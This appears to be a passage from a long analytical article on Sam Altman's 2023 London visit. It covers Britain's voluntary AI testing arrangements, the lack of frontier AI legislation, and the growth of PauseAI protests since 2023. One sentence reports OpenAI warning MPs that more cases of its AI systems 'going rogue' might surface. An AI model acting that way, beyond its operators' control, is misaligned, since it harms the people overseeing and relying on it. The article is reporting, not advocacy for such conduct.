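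The dispute over weights suggests that the companies had influence. Officials concluded that staying on good terms with them mattered more than pressing for deeper access, since the institute could do nothing without their cooperation. TIME noted that from one angle the institute looks like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to companies that release potentially dangerous systems as they please. But the executives cannot have talked Sunak out of a law on 24 May, because eight weeks earlier he had published his decision not to introduce one. If they changed his policy, they did so by making him take extreme risks more seriously. In his June speech he cited the warnings of "the very pioneers of AI".

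Defenders of the arrangement reply that it gave the state technical access it would otherwise have lacked. Before the institute existed, only the developers could run such tests, and they had a commercial reason to proceed whatever the results. A law would have taken years, and a government without its own experts might have written a bad one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and that safety bodies in other countries were using its testing software.

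This is a good defence of starting with voluntary cooperation, but it doesn't justify keeping it voluntary once the institute had its experts. Nor does it justify leaving trade unions and academics out of the talks, since their presence would hardly have made Altman withhold his models.

### OpenAI's business in Britain

On 28 June 2023, five weeks after the meeting, OpenAI (2023) chose London for its first office outside the United States. Altman called it an opportunity to "drive innovation in AGI development and policy". The Decoder's *OpenAI opens first international office in London* noted that the city is in Europe but not in the EU. OpenAI's stated reason, the city's supply of skilled people, is enough to explain the choice without Altman's warning to Brussels. Google DeepMind was already in London, and less than three months later OpenAI announced an office in Dublin, which is in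 the EU.

On 21 July 2025, Altman and Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, signed a second agreement between OpenAI and the British government. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about economic growth. According to OpenAI (2025), the two sides would explore using AI in public services, building the infrastructure for it, and sharing more technical information with the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* describes the memorandum as voluntary and "not legally binding", and the government did not commit to buying anything. The joint statement of 2023 was not binding either.

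By then, however, the government was already an OpenAI customer. Officials used one of the company's models to sort responses to public consultations, and another tool built on its technology answered small businesses' questions about regulations. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who depend on a company's tools may be more likely to favour it. That is a reasonable worry, though the government could still switch to a competitor.

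OpenAI had over 100 employees in London at the time of the memorandum. In 2026 it said it would make the city its largest research centre outside the United States, and it leased 88,500 square feet in King's Cross, its first dedicated office space in London, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised it. In October OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also backed a new £100 million British laboratory for AI and biosecurity (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*).

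### Seventeen days without access

The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became obvious in September 2026. On 22 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). "They're American companies," a senior US official told Politico.

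Access returned after 17 days. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes this to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Sunak had negotiated with three executives in 2023, but by 2026 their consent was no longer enough, because their own government could overrule it.

### Britain still has no frontier AI law

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to Labour, which had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than two years later, Britain has no such law. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. For example, the government has no statutory power to obtain models or stop a company from deploying one, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The lack of a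 reporting duty was topical because OpenAI had told MPs in October that more cases of its AI systems going rogue might come to light, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026).

Smith reported in October, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), that ministers had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since ministers can have the power to test some models without a duty to test all of them, but together they leave companies unsure what to expect.

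Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement on AI regulation first, and plans to seek one when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting is risky, because the government's own AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

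Reynolds's main argument was that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. Altman had raised the same possibility about the EU in May 2023. The EU passed its law anyway and OpenAI stayed, although some products arrived there late. Reynolds's fear is more plausible for Britain than it was for the EU, because Britain is a smaller market and companies would lose less by leaving it. But Britain had no such law in September 2026, when it lost access to new models because of a request from Washington.

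## The protest outside the lecture hall

Between the UCL talk and his meeting with Sunak, Altman stopped to speak to a few protesters who wanted OpenAI to give up its main goal. They had stood by the entrance with signs, leaflets and a megaphone while hundreds of people queued to hear him.

Kahn counted half a dozen young men, and The Verge described "a handful". MIT Technology Review's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026) describes, from memory, only two or three people heckling. The 2023 counts are more reliable than a memory almost three years old, though the numbers may also differ because people came and went.

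One sign read "don't build AGI" and another "Stop the suicide AGI race". In their leaflets, the protesters urged people to "Stand up against Sam Altman's dangerous vision for the future", according to Perrigo. A man with a megaphone accused Altman of having a Messiah complex and of risking humanity's destruction for his ego. But the group also stopped chanting to talk with curious audience members.

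### Who the protesters were

Reporters named two of the protesters. Gideon Futerman, 20, was an Oxford student working on solar geoengineering and existential risk. Alistair Stewart, 27, who helped organise the protest, was taking a master's degree in political science and ethics at UCL. Stewart had spent almost five years as a British Army officer, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI.

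Stewart told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, a campaign founded that year, which had begun picketing Google DeepMind's London office that week. PauseAI also lists the UCL demonstration as "not officially PauseAI". However, the two groups made the same demand, and Stewart had organised the DeepMind picket too. In its published plan, PauseAI (2023) put him in charge of the banner and the press release, and aimed for up to 30 people. Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, found two people there, Stewart and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old research engineer, with a stall of academic papers and chocolate brownies. Miller now runs PauseAI's British branch.

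Three weeks earlier, in a forum post called *Alistair's Shortform*, Stewart had explained his reasons for protesting. He argued that activists who create disruption and publicity make people think about a neglected problem, which can eventually lead to new laws. He thought a halt to AI development might be easier to win than a halt to new fossil fuel licences, because fewer companies were involved and society had less to lose. His list of possible tactics, mostly borrowed from the British climate movement, ran from pickets to sabotage of computing equipment, and the protests he organised that month were at the mild end.

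Another forum user objected that a small group acting on its own judgement could do damage that most of its allies had foreseen, such as turning AI engineers against safety work or making alignment research look crazy. This is a good argument against blockades, but it hardly applies to leaflets and conversation, and Altman was evidently willing to talk.

### The demand for a pause

Stewart wanted companies to stop developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment". The threshold came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published in March 2023. Its thousands of signatories, including Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training such systems for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies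 did not agree quickly.

Stewart's version of the pause was much more demanding than a six-month one because it would last until researchers solved alignment, which they might never do. A six-month pause would have had little effect on OpenAI, because Altman had told the Senate on 16 May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Stewart's version could have ended the company's work on AGI. The demand, as reported, did not specify what would count as a solution or who would decide.

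In *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 post, Miller describes PauseAI's proposal for an international agency that would determine when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Until then, governments would enforce a pause by controlling the supply of AI chips, which only a few companies can make. The agency resembles the authority that Altman and his colleagues proposed two days before the UCL talk. Their authority could inspect the largest projects and restrict how developers deployed the results, whereas PauseAI wants such projects to stop until the agency decides they can safely continue.

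Both proposals would have left ChatGPT on sale. Stewart told Kahn that AI was already threatening jobs and spreading bias and misinformation, but a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would not have affected the products causing those harms.

### Stewart's figure on extinction

Stewart cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which invited about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The group asked them to assume that AI would one day match humans at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

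The median answer, however, was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. Only 738 people replied, a response rate of 17%, and they may have been more worried than those who didn't. Publishing papers on machine learning also doesn't make somebody good at predicting its effects on civilisation. Stewart could have used a more alarming number from a 2021 survey mentioned in the discussion under his forum post. Its median estimate was 32.5%, but its 44 respondents were all researchers who worked on AI risk.

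AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The result Stewart quoted was therefore not peculiar to one sample, although both surveys could share the same bias.

Futerman told Perrigo that "a very large number" of those who thought AI was on track for AGI also thought a bad future more likely than a good one. In the second survey, from 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Futerman was talking about a narrower group, so this does not refute him, but the view he described was not typical of the field. The case for a pause does not require bad outcomes to be more likely than good ones, just as most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5%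 chance of crashing.

### Futerman's two-sided argument

Futerman argued that OpenAI should stop whether or not Altman's claims about AGI were true. "Look, maybe he's selling a grift. I sure as hell hope he is," he told The Verge. In that case, he said, Altman was hyping systems that already did enough harm to justify stopping them. If Altman was right and OpenAI was building something generally intelligent, the dangers were "far, far, far bigger".

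The first half does not support the pause that Stewart wanted. If AGI is hype, the harms come from existing products, and the remedy is to regulate or withdraw them. A ban on stronger systems would then have little effect, because they would not be coming anyway.

The second half leaves out that the benefits would also be far bigger if Altman was right. If AI could cure diseases, every year of delay would mean more deaths. Futerman needed to show that the danger outweighed this, but the published quotations include no attempt to do so.

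Stewart's own argument was more cautious and therefore better. He did not necessarily think Altman was wrong to predict a prosperous future, but saw "too much uncertainty" to leave it to chance. Even a modest risk of extinction could justify a long delay, because delay only postpones the benefits of AI, while extinction would remove them for good. But the argument works only if waiting lowers the risk. It might not if researchers need stronger systems to make progress on safety, or if less careful developers carry on. Altman raised the first of these problems when he came outside.

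### Altman's reply

There was probably only one conversation, although the reports can suggest two. Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), summarising the Guardian, places a debate after Altman's speech to an Oxford business society, which would be the Oxford Guild event at the Londoner hotel. But the sign it mentions, "stop the AGI suicide race", is almost identical to the one Perrigo saw at UCL, and no other report mentions protesters at the hotel.

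Altman's timetable also points to UCL. Wired's profile of OpenAI, *What Does OpenAI Really Want?*, describes four appearances on the same day: a private discussion above a pub, the Oxford Guild, a session with about 100 entrepreneurs and engineers, and finally UCL, for which Altman was almost late. The Guild talk was therefore also on 24 May. He went straight from there to the engineers' session, which left little time for a debate. Futerman's university may explain the mix-up, and he may be the unnamed student in the Guardian's report.

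The conversation lasted "a minute or so" by Stewart's account. One of the students told Altman to stop trying to build AGI and work on making AI systems safe instead. Since they both thought AGI could be very dangerous, the student said, "I don't understand why we should be taking the risk."

Altman replied that a race towards AGI was bad, but so was "not making safety progress", and that safety progress required "capability progress", meaning stronger systems. Futerman gave Perrigo a similar account, in which Altman said he understood the protesters' concerns, but that safety and capabilities could not be separated and he didn't think the development could be stopped. Altman also said OpenAI was not a player in the race, which Futerman found absurd. Altman was confident in OpenAI's safety work, as he had been on stage.

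He had a point about safety and capabilities. OpenAI trained its models on people's ratings of their answers, which made the models both more useful and less likely to produce harmful text. Some flaws may also appear only in stronger systems. But safety research that needs stronger models doesn't necessarily need them as fast as OpenAI was building them. In May 2023 nobody understood how GPT-4 worked inside, so researchers would have had plenty to study during a pause.

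If developers can find a dangerous flaw only by building the dangerous system, they have to take the risk that the protesters wanted to avoid. Stewart said he left "slightly more worried than I was before", because he did not know what made Altman think the approach would work.

Altman's claim that nobody could stop the development is hard to reconcile with his own proposals. The post of 22 May expressed doubt that a ban on superintelligence would work, but it also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. Inspectors who could enforce a low limit could probably also enforce a complete stop. Persuading companies and governments to accept a stop would be harder, and Altman may well have been right that nobody could do that.

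### The statement on extinction

Six days later, on 30 May, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of scientists also signed.

After that, the UCL protesters' main fear was hard to dismiss as a fringe view. But the statement contains no policy, so a person could sign it and want a pause, a licensing agency or simply more research. PauseAI (2023) quoted it when announcing a June protest outside the government's Office for AI. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November, PauseAI (2023) told companies whose leaders sign such statements to show that they would rather not build the technology if they had the choice, and asked them to support a pause "in principle".

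### London protests since 2023

The protests stayed small for two years. PauseAI held several in London that summer and one at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. In June 2025 a few dozen people gathered outside Google DeepMind, which PauseAI (2025) accused of breaking promises about safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to the Islington Tribune's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*.

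On 28 February 2026 a much larger crowd marched from OpenAI's London office past its competitors' offices. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while one of the organisers claimed 500 over the whole day. The marchers made a more modest demand than the protesters at UCL had. They wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would pause if every other developer did too and independent auditors verified it. Hassabis had already said he would support this, according to PauseAI (2026). OpenAI declined to comment on the march.

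The demand was easier for Altman to accept than Stewart's because it did not require OpenAI to stop while others continued. Accepting it was also less likely to have consequences, because a joint pause might never happen.

PauseAI had organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with the present effects of AI. The coalition brought in more people than PauseAI had managed alone, but many marchers cared most about data centres, jobs or artists' copyright. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, one participant expected AI to kill everyone but was otherwise "pretty bullish on AI progress", and called the complaints about water use dumb.

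Altman's home was attacked in April 2026. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) examined the groups facing questions about the attack, and PauseAI (2026) responded that it channels people's fear into peaceful, democratic action.

The biggest surge came in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links that month's protest at Downing Street to another Anthropic researcher's warning that the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10%. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November. On 5 December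 hundreds more marched to Downing Street with Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, this time with data centres and the power of technology companies among their main targets.

### Effects on policy and opinion

No government has imposed a pause, and nothing suggests that the UCL protest changed Altman's mind or OpenAI's plans. The best evidence of influence comes from PauseAI's later work with politicians. In August 2025 PauseAI published an open letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, criticising Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A couple of months later the company gave the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release. Miller presents this as notable, and the letter may have helped. But Google DeepMind had shared earlier models with the institute, so it may have returned to its usual practice.

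PauseAI's British branch also helped to arrange a parliamentary debate in December 2025. Miller believes that three MPs used the group's notes in their speeches, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, tabled an amendment it had proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. When a reader pressed Miller about a film screening in Parliament meant to inform members about AI laws, he conceded that only two MPs and one peer had attended. Ministers later proposed their own clause for the same bill that would let them inspect AI companies, but there is no sign that they took the idea from PauseAI.

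Public support for restricting AI seems to have come before the protests grew. In an autumn 2023 poll by YouGov and the advocacy group Control AI, 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to the Campaign for AI Safety (2023). Protests in London were still tiny then, so they can hardly have produced that majority. Miller expects progress in AI to be the main cause of his movement's growth, and the rush of new members in September 2026 is consistent with that.

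Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's global head, told MIT Technology Review at the February march that he did not think pressure on companies would "ever work". He hoped instead to slow them down by protecting whistleblowers and making jobs in AI less attractive. Most of the marchers were counting on governments. Stewart had been too in 2023, when he told Kahn he wanted the public to push politicians to regulate AI.
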